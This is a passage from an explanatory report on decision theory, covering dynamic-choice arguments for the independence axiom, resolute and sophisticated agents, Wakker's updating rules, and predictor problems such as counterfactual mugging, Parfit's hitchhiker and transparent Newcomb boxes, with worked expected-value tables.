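- *Reduction*: as above, only the overall probability of each outcome matters.

(Hammond and Machina call the second premise consequentialism. Thoma uses that word for the demand that choices in a tree match the best initial plan, which is closer to the first premise.)

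To derive independence, suppose an agent finds gamble A at least as good as gamble B, and let C be any other gamble. Consider a decision tree in which the agent reaches a choice between A and B with probability p, and otherwise gets C.

1. If A and B were the whole problem, the agent would be willing to choose A.
2. By decision-tree separability, it is also willing to choose A when it reaches that choice inside the tree.
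3. By dynamic consistency, planning to choose A must have been at least as good at the start as planning to choose B.
4. By reduction, the two plans are worth the same as the one-stage gambles pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C, so the first of these is at least as good as the second.

The same steps work for a strict preference for A over B, which gives the other half of the axiom. Deriving expected utility from independence also requires the agent's ranking of gambles to be complete, transitive and continuous, as in the proof above. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) states the theorem with the further condition that shifting probability towards better prizes improves a gamble.

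The result depends on reduction. Sarin and Wakker use the example of a firm that is uncertain about its production costs and the size of its market. If it learns its costs first, decision-tree separability lets it assess the high-cost branches on their own. If it learns the market size first, it can assess the big-market branches on their own. A firm that ranks its plans the same way whatever order the news arrives in must satisfy both conditions, which together make every set of branches separable. A firm that cares about the order can satisfy one condition without the other.

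Gul and Lantto tried weakening decision-tree separability instead. They require only that the agent still be willing to choose the gamble it considered best at the start, if that gamble is still available and no new options have appeared. They argue that the agent can hardly be disappointed in this case, since it hasn't lost anything it wanted.

Given dynamic consistency and the other assumptions, this requirement is equivalent to *betweenness*. If an agent that satisfies betweenness is indifferent between two gambles, it is also indifferent between either of them and a lottery that decides which one it gets. The cautious agent violates betweenness. It values a sure 25 and a coin toss for 100 or nothing at 25 each, but if another coin decides which of the two it gets, it values the result at only 18.75. So rank-dependent utility conflicts with dynamic consistency even when the agent has to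 ignore much less of the past.

Betweenness also lets the agent plan for each branch separately. If the best plans for getting to work are "drive if it rains, cycle if it's sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it's sunny", then "drive if it rains, walk if it's sunny" must be just as good. If an agent violates betweenness, the right choice for rainy days may depend on what it would do on sunny ones.

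### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

An agent that rejects independence must reject at least one of Hammond's premises. Which one it rejects depends on which of the three usual ways of choosing over time it follows.

The agent that made both trades above is *naive*. It forms a plan but then does whatever looks best at each point, so it gives up the premise of dynamic consistency. Allais apparently saw nothing wrong with that. According to Sarin and Wakker, he argued that choices made before information arrives need not agree with choices made afterwards.

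A *sophisticated* agent plans around its own later choices, so it always acts as it predicted. It still doesn't carry out the plan it judged best at the start, because it knows it wouldn't follow that plan through. It therefore gives up dynamic consistency too. Its foresight lets it avoid the trader's swaps, but it will pay $9,000 to commit itself to doing something it could have done for free.

A *resolute* agent keeps dynamic consistency and gives up decision-tree separability. As Wakker (1997) describes in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, the agent lists every plan, works out the overall probabilities of each plan's outcomes, picks the best plan, and follows it throughout. In the first Allais tree, the agent takes the sure million after a low number, although it would have gambled if it had faced that choice alone.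 Neither the trader nor the seller of commitments can make money from it. Updateless choice in the coin bet with a predictor has the same structure, since that agent also acts on a plan it would not choose afresh.

Resolute choice has its own problems. The economist Robert Strotz, writing in 1956 about choice without uncertainty, thought that nobody could stick to such a plan unless something bound them to it. Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen argue that people can. Even if they are right, the agent must keep track of a lot, because its choice today may depend on everything that might have happened to it but didn't. Machina replies that the agent can ignore events from long ago once their influence has faded. That makes the method usable, but an agent that ignores them while they still matter a little no longer follows the best initial plan exactly.

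### Whether a sure loss is a reason to change one's preferences

Thoma argues that paying for nothing, though it looks like a mistake for anyone who wants money, gives the agent no reason to adopt separable preferences. Her argument depends on what the agent's ends are.

Suppose that an agent's preferences between gambles are among its ends, so that it wants certain gambles for their own sake and not only for their prizes. When Frieda hears in the second tree that her number is 11 or lower, she prefers the sure million to the gamble, and taking the million serves that preference. This goes against her original plan, but the gambles she compared when she made the plan are no longer available. If her preferences over those original gambles still define her ends, she should stick to her plan, and her preference between the remaining options gives her no reason to do otherwise. Hammond's argument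 requires her both to act on her current preference and to match her original plan, and Thoma finds no account of her ends that supports both. If both sets of preferences count, Frieda has to find a compromise, but she doesn't have to give up either set.

Another drawback of treating preferences between gambles as ends is that almost nothing then counts as a mistake. Someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could prefer a fixed prize to a gamble that pays more in every branch. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy could refuse to add free extra candy for one of them, because the chances would no longer be equally good. Anyone who criticises Frieda for a sure loss therefore has to assume that only outcomes matter to her and that gambles are just means to them.

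On that assumption the loss is a real fault, but Frieda also doesn't have to follow her preferences between gambles. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, which cares only about how many cookies it eats and can have either 40 cookies or a coin toss for 100. Neither option clearly serves its desire for cookies better, so it may choose either. This would not hold if the sure option were 99 cookies. In the same way, Frieda may take the gamble that her plan requires, even though she would now rather have the sure million. Or she may abandon the plan and refuse to pay for a commitment. Either way, she avoids the loss and can keep her non-separable preferences.

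In another defense of agents like Frieda, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had argued that a sophisticated agent does nothing wrong in paying, because the cheaper course isn't really available to someone who knows she won't follow it. Thoma replies that it is unavailable only because Frieda insists on acting on her current preference between gambles, which she isn't required to do if only outcomes matter.

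A defender of expected utility can object that preferences are supposed to guide choice. If an agent values one option at 1.65 and another at 1, it needs a further rule for when to take the option worth 1. And on the common view that preferences are whatever an agent's choices reveal, an agent can't regularly choose against its preferences. On that view, an agent that always takes the sure million after planning to do so has preferences that depend on the past.

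This objection is fair, but the argument for separability still fails. The further rule can be as simple as following the best initial plan, and calling the resulting behaviour a preference that depends on the past just gives a new name to what Hammond's second premise rules out. Thoma accepts that separable preferences are one good way to avoid a sure loss. The threat of exploitation shows that an agent must give something up, without showing that it should keep independence.

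### The mother and the second toss

Resolute choice is easier to accept if the agent has a reason, at the later point, to care about what might have happened. In Machina's best-known example, the agent has such a reason. A mother has an indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but she thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to pick a child herself. She announces that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails, and the coin lands heads.

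After losing the coin toss, Benjamin asks for another. He points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat outright, and that those are her options now. If she considers only what can still happen, he is right. But then the loser of each later toss can make the same argument, and she would never hand over the treat.

Most parents would give it to Abigail. Machina's explanation is that the first toss still counts, because Benjamin has already used up his chance. In a passage that Thoma quotes, Machina writes that for someone with non-separable preferences, a risk that the agent bore but that did not materialise is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of having become irrelevant. He applies the same idea to gambling. On his view, an agent that has just survived an 89 per cent risk of winning nothing is in a different position from one that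 never ran that risk, and may reasonably choose differently.

The case of the mother is convincing, partly because the chances themselves explain why she shouldn't toss again. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that someone who tosses again after one result, but not after the other, gives the two people unequal chances. If the mother would toss again only after heads, Benjamin's overall chance is 3/4 and Abigail's is 1/4. A second toss would make the first one unfair. (Another explanation, which Bradley and Stefánsson think compatible with theirs, is that the treat belongs to the winner once the coin has landed.)

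Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder version, in which the fair choice wastes some of the good. A benefactor can give a good to Robbie, or toss a coin to decide which of two other people gets it, in which case the winner gets slightly less. Once the coin has landed, she could avoid the waste by giving the whole good to Robbie after all. They say that this would destroy a benefit she had already conferred, the chance that each of the other two had. A later act can matter to an earlier chance, odd as that seems, because whether the toss gave the two a chance depends on what she does after this result and what she would have done after the other. If she was always going to give the good to Robbie, the toss never gave either of them a chance.

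It is less clear that this helps the gambler. Gul and Lantto suspect that examples like Machina's depend more on fairness and indivisible prizes than on rational choice under uncertainty. Benjamin received a fair chance, and the mother can point to it when she refuses him. Frieda survived the risk of a high number, but she can't so easily say what she got from it or why it should make her turn down a sure million. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the past draw doesn't matter here, so they treat the Allais choices differently.

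### Caring about when the news arrives

Bradley and Stefánsson give up reduction for the Allais choices. Their agent wants to eliminate risk, or the regret of having passed up a guaranteed prize. If it chooses between 2A and 2B before the draw, neither gamble guarantees anything, so it takes 2B for the larger prize. In the two-stage tree, it knows that after a low number it can get $1 million for certain, so it plans from the start to take the sure million and later does. This agent is sophisticated, but it never wishes it could commit to a different choice. Bradley and Stefánsson add that it should prefer to choose after the announcement rather than before, in which case it has no reason to pay for a commitment.

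This approach works particularly well for the preference for known chances over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportions. A bet on red has a known 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on black could have any chance from 0 to 2/3. Suppose somebody draws a ball and announces that it isn't green. The chance of red could now be anything from 1/3, if there are no green balls, to 1, if there are no black ones. The bet on red no longer has a known chance of winning, so an agent that cares about known chances has a good reason to value it differently. An agent that knows the announcement is coming can allow for this in its plan.

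Giving up reduction also helps the cautious agent with r(p) = p², because the agent then plans to gamble and has no use for a commitment. Suppose it works backwards through the first Allais tree. It values the gamble after a low number at 1.65, so it treats the whole tree as an 89 per cent chance of 1 and an 11 per cent chance of 1.65. By its own rule this is worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, which is more than the 1 it gets from the sure million.

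But it now values 1B at 0.990 when the organiser draws the ticket in one go and at 1.008 when the organiser first announces whether the number is above 11, even though every ticket pays the same in both cases. The agent would pay for the announcement even with no choice to make after hearing it. With Ellsberg's urn, the agent has some reason to care about the announcement because it changes what the agent knows about the chances, but here the agent knew all the chances from the beginning.

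Sarin and Wakker prove a further limit on agents that work backwards through a two-stage tree using rank-dependent utility. If such an agent also wants its overall ranking of plans in that tree to have the rank-dependent form, it can depart from expected utility only in the last stage. Agents that satisfy betweenness can depart from it only in the first stage. These limits do not apply to an agent that judges each act by the lowest expected utility it has under any of several probability distributions, at least when the agent treats its uncertainties at different stages as independent.

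Thoma has a more basic objection to explaining such preferences by attitudes to chances. She argues that once an agent values chances for their own sake, instrumental rationality doesn't require it to value a larger chance of a good prize more than a smaller one. Even choosing an option that is worse in every branch can then be rational under the theory. Bradley and Stefánsson already accept something like this for fairness, since their benefactor may toss the coin even though giving the good to Robbie would do more good however the coin lands. They could reply that her reason for tossing it is intelligible, and that not every attitude to chances has such a reason. That seems a good answer for the benefactor, but it relies on a judgement about reasons, as Broome's defence of redescribed outcomes did.

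### Which premise people violate

Experiments can show which premise people give up, though not which one a rational agent should. Most of them build on Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. In one version, Kahneman and Tversky added a first stage with a 75 per cent chance of ending the game with nothing, and asked 141 people to choose before that stage. Of these, 78 per cent chose the 3,000. When the same overall chances were presented in a single stage, as a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent chose the 4,000. People seem to have ignored the first stage, which violates reduction, although the payoffs were hypothetical.

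Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, paid their subjects real money. They split the possible explanations of the pattern into four principles of dynamic choice, and designed the experiment so that they could interpret the results without assuming any of the four. Their subjects violated timing independence, the principle that people should choose the same way before an early stage of uncertainty as after it. In this report's terms, this looks most like a failure of dynamic consistency. Hey and Paradiso, in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, compared people's preferences over three decision problems that were strategically equivalent but resolved the uncertainty at different times. They also concluded that timing independence is a poor assumption.

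Decision-tree separability has held up better in tests. It is hard to test outside the laboratory because people with different histories rarely face the same choice. On the game show *Deal or No Deal*, for example, contestants' willingness to take risks seems to vary with their earlier luck, but their luck also changes which prizes are left. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) avoided this problem by giving separate groups the same decision after three different histories, and found no evidence that the history affected people's choices.

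*When Allais meets Ulysses*, an experiment in which the same subjects faced lotteries with uncertainty resolving at different times, found that the size of the probabilities was an important factor in violations of reduction. Overall, the evidence gives little support to resolute choice as a description of ordinary gamblers. Machina's claim that past risk still counts may be true of a mother with two children but not of most people who have just survived the first round of a lottery.

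### Decisions in the branch that didn't happen

Wakker found a complication for resolute agents that earlier writers had mostly overlooked. If an agent cares about what it would have received in another branch, and would have had a choice there, it has to consider what it would have chosen.

In his example, an event E has a 50% chance of happening. If E happens, the agent chooses between X (a 50% chance of $112), Y (a 50% chance of $100), and Z (a sure $40). If E doesn't happen, it chooses between A (a 50% chance of $100) and B (a sure $40). The agent gets nothing if it loses a gamble. A plan specifies one choice for each case, so XA means choosing X if E happens and A if it doesn't.

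Wakker scores the plans with rank-dependent utility, using a utility function and probability weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments in 1992. Plan XA, for instance, gives a 1/4 chance of $112 and a 1/4 chance of $100. The prizes have utilities of about 63.6 and 57.5 and get weights of 0.291 and 0.130, so the plan is worth 0.291 × 63.6 + 0.130 × 57.5 = 26.0. The values of all six plans are:

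| If E happens | With A otherwise | With B otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| X | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Y | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Z | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The certain $40 from ZB scores high because this rule gives certainty a high value, as many people do. But the best plan is XA, so if E happens, a resolute agent chooses X.

Now suppose we want to know whether the agent prefers Y or Z after E. *Committed updating* holds the other branch fixed at A, because A belongs to the best plan. Writing V for the value of a plan and R for an option after E, we get

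V_E(R) = V(RA).

Y then scores 24.2 and Z scores 23.9, so the agent prefers Y. *Strategic updating* pairs each option with whatever choice in the other branch suits it best:

V_E(R) = max over C of V(RC),

where C ranges over the options the agent would have had if E had not happened. Y still scores 24.2, but Z now scores 25.7, because it goes well with B. The agent prefers Z.

Wakker argues that a resolute agent should update strategically. If X had never been available, the best plan would have been ZB, and the agent would have chosen Z. He proves that, for any set of options after E, those with the highest strategic value are exactly the ones a resolute agent chooses. Under committed updating, however, the value of Z depends on an option that the agent isn't comparing it with. X goes best with A, which gives Z a low value. If X were replaced by something that goes best with B, the value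 of Z would rise to 25.7 with no change to Z itself.

Committed updating is still correct in some situations. If the agent planned on XA and learns only after E that X is no longer available, then it would have chosen A in the other branch, because it would still have believed that X was available. Wakker accepts this but attributes it to the agent's having been misinformed. Such surprises are common enough that the answer often depends on what the agent would have known in the other branch, as well as on which options it had.

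The commitment also matters in the mother's case. Suppose she had announced nothing, and the coin lands heads. Under strategic updating, giving the treat to either child is as good as a fair toss, because she could have given it to the other child on tails. Only her announcement fixes what would have happened on tails, and so gives her a reason to favour Abigail now.

The choice between the two kinds of updating also affects how far a resolute agent departs from expected utility in the long run. Kim Border and Uzi Segal showed in 1994 that if the value of a plan varies smoothly with the probabilities, and the agent holds the other branch fixed, the agent's preferences after E approach expected utility as E becomes less probable. This happens because the possible plans then differ only slightly, and a smooth function is nearly linear over small differences. Anyone's present situation was very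 improbable long ago, so a resolute agent that updates this way should end up behaving much like an expected utility maximiser.

Under strategic updating this need not happen. In Wakker's counterexample, X and Z are new gambles, and Y is a coin toss between them with an extra dollar added to every prize. Two plans tie for best, one combining X with A and the other combining Z with B. After E, the agent is indifferent between X and Z and prefers both to Y, however improbable E was. An expected utility maximiser who was indifferent between X and Z would be equally happy with a coin toss between them, and so would prefer Y to both because of the extra dollar.

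Strategic updating lets an agent easily justify choosing Z after E by saying that it would have chosen B if E had not occurred, a claim it will never have to act on. Wakker acknowledges that readers may find such "vacuous promises" unsatisfactory, but says they should then question resolute choice itself rather than his way of updating. The promise is vacuous because the agent's payoff after E does not depend on what it would have done in the other branch, although it can when a predictor is involved.

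## Modelling an agent that decides in one branch and is paid in another

A predictor makes Wakker's vacuous promises matter, and a simple table shows by how much.

### Counterfactual mugging

The coin bet with a predictor was a small version of the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. On heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails.

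Nesov adds conditions that rule out the easy reasons to pay. The agent didn't know about the game before the toss, so it couldn't have signed a contract that would fine it for refusing. Its choice will change nothing else in the actual world, and it will never meet Omega again. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that if the game were repeated, even a causal agent would seem to have a reason to pay, since paying now could improve its chance of winning $10,000 in the next round.

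*SUDT*, a post presenting a simplified version of updateless choice, models such problems with the usual probabilities and utilities. It adds a list of the situations in which the agent must choose, the actions available in each, and an outcome for every combination of a possible world and a policy.

In counterfactual mugging there are two worlds, heads and tails, each with probability ½. The agent makes a choice in only one situation, which is hearing that the coin landed tails. It can pay or refuse, so there are two policies:

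| Policy | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the notation used above, x_heads(π) is 10,000 if π is the policy of paying and 0 otherwise.

Omega doesn't have to be infallible. Suppose its forecast is right with probability q, whichever policy the agent has. A payer gets the $10,000 on heads only if the forecast is right, and a refuser gets it only if the forecast is wrong:

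V(pay) = ½ × 10,000q − ½ × 100 = 5,000q − 50

V(refuse) = ½ × 10,000(1 − q) = 5,000(1 − q)

Subtracting the second from the first and doubling, we find that paying is better when

(2q − 1) × 10,000 > 100,

which means q > 0.505. At exactly 0.505 both policies are worth $2,475. At 0.9, paying is worth $4,450 and refusing $500.

The factor 2q − 1 measures how much the policy changes the chance of a favourable forecast. More generally, if Omega forecasts payment with probability a for payers and b for refusers, paying is better when (a − b) × 10,000 > 100. At these stakes, a only has to exceed b by more than one percentage point.

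### After the agent hears "tails"

An agent that first conditions on the news gives tails a probability of 1, so only the tails column counts. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing $0, however accurate Omega is.

As in the smaller bet, causal and evidential agents condition on the news that the coin landed tails and refuse to pay. The evidential agent refuses even though it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Paying Omega, like taking one box, is evidence of a favourable forecast, but on tails the forecast doesn't affect what the agent receives.

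A commenter on *SUDT* points out that an agent can reach the same answer without conditioning if it doesn't care what happens in worlds it isn't in. We can represent this by replacing both entries in the heads column with a constant k. Paying is then worth ½k − 50 and refusing ½k, so the agent refuses. Paying is therefore better in this model only if the agent still values the money on heads after it learns that the coin landed tails. The post's author replies that not caring and conditioning can give different answers when the agent's choice determines whether it exists. The agent then has to compare k with the value of the outcomes in which it exists, and conditioning doesn't provide a value for k.

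A causal agent calculates that paying gains $4,950 on average only if it keeps the prior probabilities and also evaluates whole policies, letting the forecast vary with them. If it gives heads and tails ½ each but evaluates only the act of handing over the money, paying loses $50 on average, because the act can't cause the forecast and so doesn't change the heads payoff. If it evaluates whole policies and lets the forecast vary but conditions on tails, paying loses $100.

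### Selecting a policy

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make both changes at once through policy selection, their name for the updateless choice described earlier.

In one example, a researcher can blackmail an artificial stock trader by releasing a computer virus that will cost the trader at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. The virus would cost the researcher just as much, so he releases it only if he is confident that the trader will pay, which he can predict perfectly. Once the virus is out, a causal agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. An agent that selects policies compares a loss of $100 million if its policy is to pay with no loss if its policy is to refuse, so it refuses.

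Soares and Fallenstein describe this agent as acting as if it can't tell whether it is observing a real virus or is only part of the blackmailer's forecast. Its refusal is easier to accept than a payment to Omega, because the agent never actually has to refuse if the predictor is perfect. By contrast, an agent with the best policy in counterfactual mugging loses $100 half the time.

They also claim that policy selection never does worse than conditioning on observations, because responding to each observation in the ordinary way is one of the available policies. This is true if we measure performance by the average over the prior, but an agent that has already seen tails may not accept that measure.

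Policy selection alone doesn't determine which payoffs go with which policy. Suppose the researcher makes his forecast from a copy of the agent's original source code, obtained before the agent could choose anything. Nothing the agent does now can causally affect how that copy behaves, so a causal agent that selects policies still gives in. To refuse, it has to suppose that its program has a certain output wherever it runs.

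Soares and Fallenstein try to make this precise with a search for proofs. The procedure looks for a proof that some policy would produce the best outcome, and if it finds none, it moves on to the next best. But in standard logic a false statement implies everything, so if a program always outputs "low", we can prove that its outputting "medium" implies the best outcome. The search may then recommend "medium" even if "high" is better. This error doesn't arise when the procedure evaluates its own choices, but Soares and Fallenstein leave the general problem open, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

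The list of policies also grows quickly. Two actions and twenty possible observations give over a million policies. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the related objection that the method makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Real agents think of new possibilities as they go along, so an earlier self doesn't know enough to make all their decisions.

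### Drawing the dependence as a graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the same dependence with a diagram. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. *Intervening* on a variable means setting its value from outside. This cuts the arrows leading into it and changes only the variables downstream.

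A *mechanised* graph gives each variable a second node that determines how the variable responds to its inputs. For the agent's decision, this node is the decision rule, which amounts to the agent's policy when it makes only one decision. The rule influences both the decision and how the predictor forecasts, but the decision itself has no arrow to the forecast.

Write D for the decision, R for the rule, O for what the agent observes, and U for utility. The three main theories then compute different expected values:

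- Evidential: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- Causal: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- Functional: E[U | do(R = r)]

Here "do" marks an intervention. If O is tails in counterfactual mugging, the first two formulas give −$100 for paying and the third gives $4,950.

Each of the three ways of measuring a choice's effect can be used with or without conditioning on the observation, which makes six theories. MacDermott and colleagues compare them on Newcomb's problem, a transparent version of it, and the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the transparent version, the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with identical source code each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

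| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, but conditioning on observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

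Functional decision theory, as its defenders usually present it, combines two separate ideas. It does not condition on what the agent sees, and it measures the effect of a choice in a particular way. Only the first idea affects the answer for the transparent boxes, and only the second affects the answer for the twin. The agent pays Omega because of the first idea, which a causal theory can also adopt.

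The graph represents these dependences but doesn't provide a way to find them. In the twin's case, intervening on the agent's policy might mean altering the compiled program on one machine, which leaves the twin unchanged, or altering what the shared source code compiles to everywhere, which also changes the twin. These two interpretations lead to different graphs and opposite recommendations.

It is also unclear how an agent could learn the second kind of graph. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a causal agent could, in principle, estimate the effects of its acts by assigning acts at random to similar agents, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the assignment. Nobody has described an experiment that would show what happens when a program's output changes everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using the updateless evidential theory instead, since it needs only observed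 correlations. They say it seems to differ from functional decision theory only on problems that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

### Being the predictor's simulation

Neal's exception for predictors that simulate the agent also gives a causal agent a reason to pay Omega. Suppose that, when the coin lands heads, Omega makes its forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent hearing that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" may then be the simulation, in which case the coin really landed heads. If it gives each possibility a probability of ½, paying has a causal expected value of

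½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950,

the same figure as before. This approach changes the agent's beliefs about where it is instead of its decision theory. The agent also has less influence on any one occasion. It controls either the forecast or the payment, whereas a functional agent regards its choice as controlling both.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this idea extends. The first difficulty is how to divide probability among the positions the agent might be in. Suppose Omega runs its simulation before tossing the coin. If the coin then lands heads, only the simulation hears "tails", but if it lands tails, both the simulation and the real agent do. *Thirding* gives each of these three positions a probability of ⅓, because they are equally frequent on average. *Halfing* keeps heads at ½ and divides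 the other half between the two positions on tails.

Under both rules, the agent pays at Nesov's stakes, but its choice can depend on the rule when the prize is smaller. If Omega offered only $60 on heads, the policy of paying would be worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 100 = −$20. Under thirding, the agent values paying at ⅓ × 60 − ⅓ × 100, or about −$13, so it refuses. Under halfing, it values paying at ½ × 60 − ¼ × 100 = $5, so it pays and does worse on average than it would by refusing.

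In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that a causal agent that uses thirding can always follow the policy with the highest prior expected value, if everything that depends on its policy is an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors whose forecasts work like a function of independent samples of the agent's choice. They also extend it to any forecast that varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each action, but this requires the agent to have more elaborate beliefs.

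However, the agent may be able to follow other policies. Suppose Omega runs two independent simulations on heads, and gives the $10,000 only if both pay. Paying is still worth $4,950. But refusing is stable, because an agent that expects to refuse has no reason to switch. If it is one of the simulations, the other will refuse and the prize is lost anyway, and if it is real, paying costs $100. Paying with a probability of 0.005 is also stable, because the expected gain if the agent is simulated exactly balances the cost if it is real. This is the worst policy, with an average loss of 12.5 cents. Cooper and colleagues give a more complicated example, a variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the permitted probabilities of cooperating include both the best (about 0.88) and the worst (about 0.36).

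The agent must also avoid counting the prize twice, because two simulations can't each be fully responsible for the same $100. Suppose Omega again runs two simulations, but asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads. An agent that gives a probability of ⅔ to being simulated, and credits each simulation with the whole $100, will pay, although the policy loses 50 cents on average.

It is less clear what to do when the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a forecast anyway, if the forecast always matches what the agent does. That seems hard to believe when the forecast is based on a questionnaire.

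Even if there is a simulation, it has a reason to pay only if it cares about the real agent's money, because it will never receive any itself. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) shows that copies decide differently depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other. If the agent in Nesov's problem wants money only for whichever copy it happens to be, paying is worth −$50 to it, so it refuses.

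### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Derek Parfit imagined a stranded traveller and a driver who will rescue him only if the driver expects a reward in town. Once they reach town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, the reward is $1,000, and the driver judges people correctly 99 per cent of the time.

Parfit's hitchhiker, as people now call the problem, has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In that version, the predictor fills the second box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box upon seeing it full. Both problems have three outcomes that matter:

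| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable forecast, agent gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| Favourable forecast, agent keeps $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Unfavourable forecast | $1,000 | $0 |

The hitchhiker's outcomes are each $1,000 lower, which makes no difference to the choice. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) calls the two problems isomorphic. (An agent facing an empty box can still leave the other $1,000 behind, while a traveller in the desert has nothing to decide.)

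To calculate the values, we need branches whose probabilities don't depend on the policy. We can use "the driver judges correctly" and "the driver judges wrongly", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but not "rescued" and "abandoned". The policy of paying in town is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

With transparent boxes there are two possible observations and so four policies:

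| If the box is full | If it is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

A causal or evidential agent that sees a full box compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. Because it would do this, it rarely sees a full box. If it could, it would commit beforehand to taking one box, which would raise its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010.

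The hitchhiker's policy also affects how likely he is to reach town, whereas Nesov's coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy. A hitchhiker who would pay nearly always gets the ride he pays for, but an agent that pays Omega never receives anything on the occasion when it pays.

### Keeping a low card secret

Some problems have this structure without an uncannily accurate predictor. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he has a reason to state his true belief. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she would play.

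If Alice never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and says ½. She loses 25 cents whichever card she has. If she would show only a low card, a hidden card tells Bob that it must be high. Showing only a high card gives it away directly:

| Alice's policy | Loss if low | Loss if high | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only a low card | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a high card | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |
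| Always show | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |

If Alice draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs 25 cents, so she shows it if she conditions on the card. But if she is the sort of person who shows low cards, she would have lost a dollar had she drawn a high one. Hiding the low card costs 25 cents in one branch and saves 75 cents in the other, so it is worth 25 cents on average. Demski and Garrabrant consider the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Bob fills the role of the predictor just by understanding how Alice thinks.

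### What a problem has to specify

A model of this kind gives a definite answer only if the problem specifies a prior, the predictor's behaviour for every policy, and how to treat agents that randomise. Informal versions of the problem often omit at least one of these.

The prior matters because the agent may act on probabilities that its own observations have overturned. *SUDT* describes a variant in which the coin landed heads despite having only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The agent can now choose an option that is good for the world or one that destroys it. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have predicted what the agent would choose on heads and done the reverse. Under the prior, choosing destruction has a 99.9 per cent chance of a good outcome, so an updateless agent destroys the world it is in. If heads had been more likely than tails, the agent should have chosen the good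 option.

The problem statement also has to specify which prior the agent uses, because "before any observation" could describe more than one. A commenter on Nesov's post invents a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, the policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent whose prior already takes Omega's arrival into account can treat p as practically zero, but one that reasons from an earlier point needs some estimate of how common each kind of predictor is.

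The predictor's rule can also fail to determine the agent's payoff. In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts one-boxing. Neal notes that this isn't entirely coherent. If an agent would take both boxes when the second is full and only one when it is empty, any forecast will be wrong. If the agent would do the reverse, any forecast will be right, so the rule doesn't determine whether the box is full. One could ban the policy that makes every forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule, for example on what it would do if it saw a full box. This is better because it gives a payoff for all four policies.

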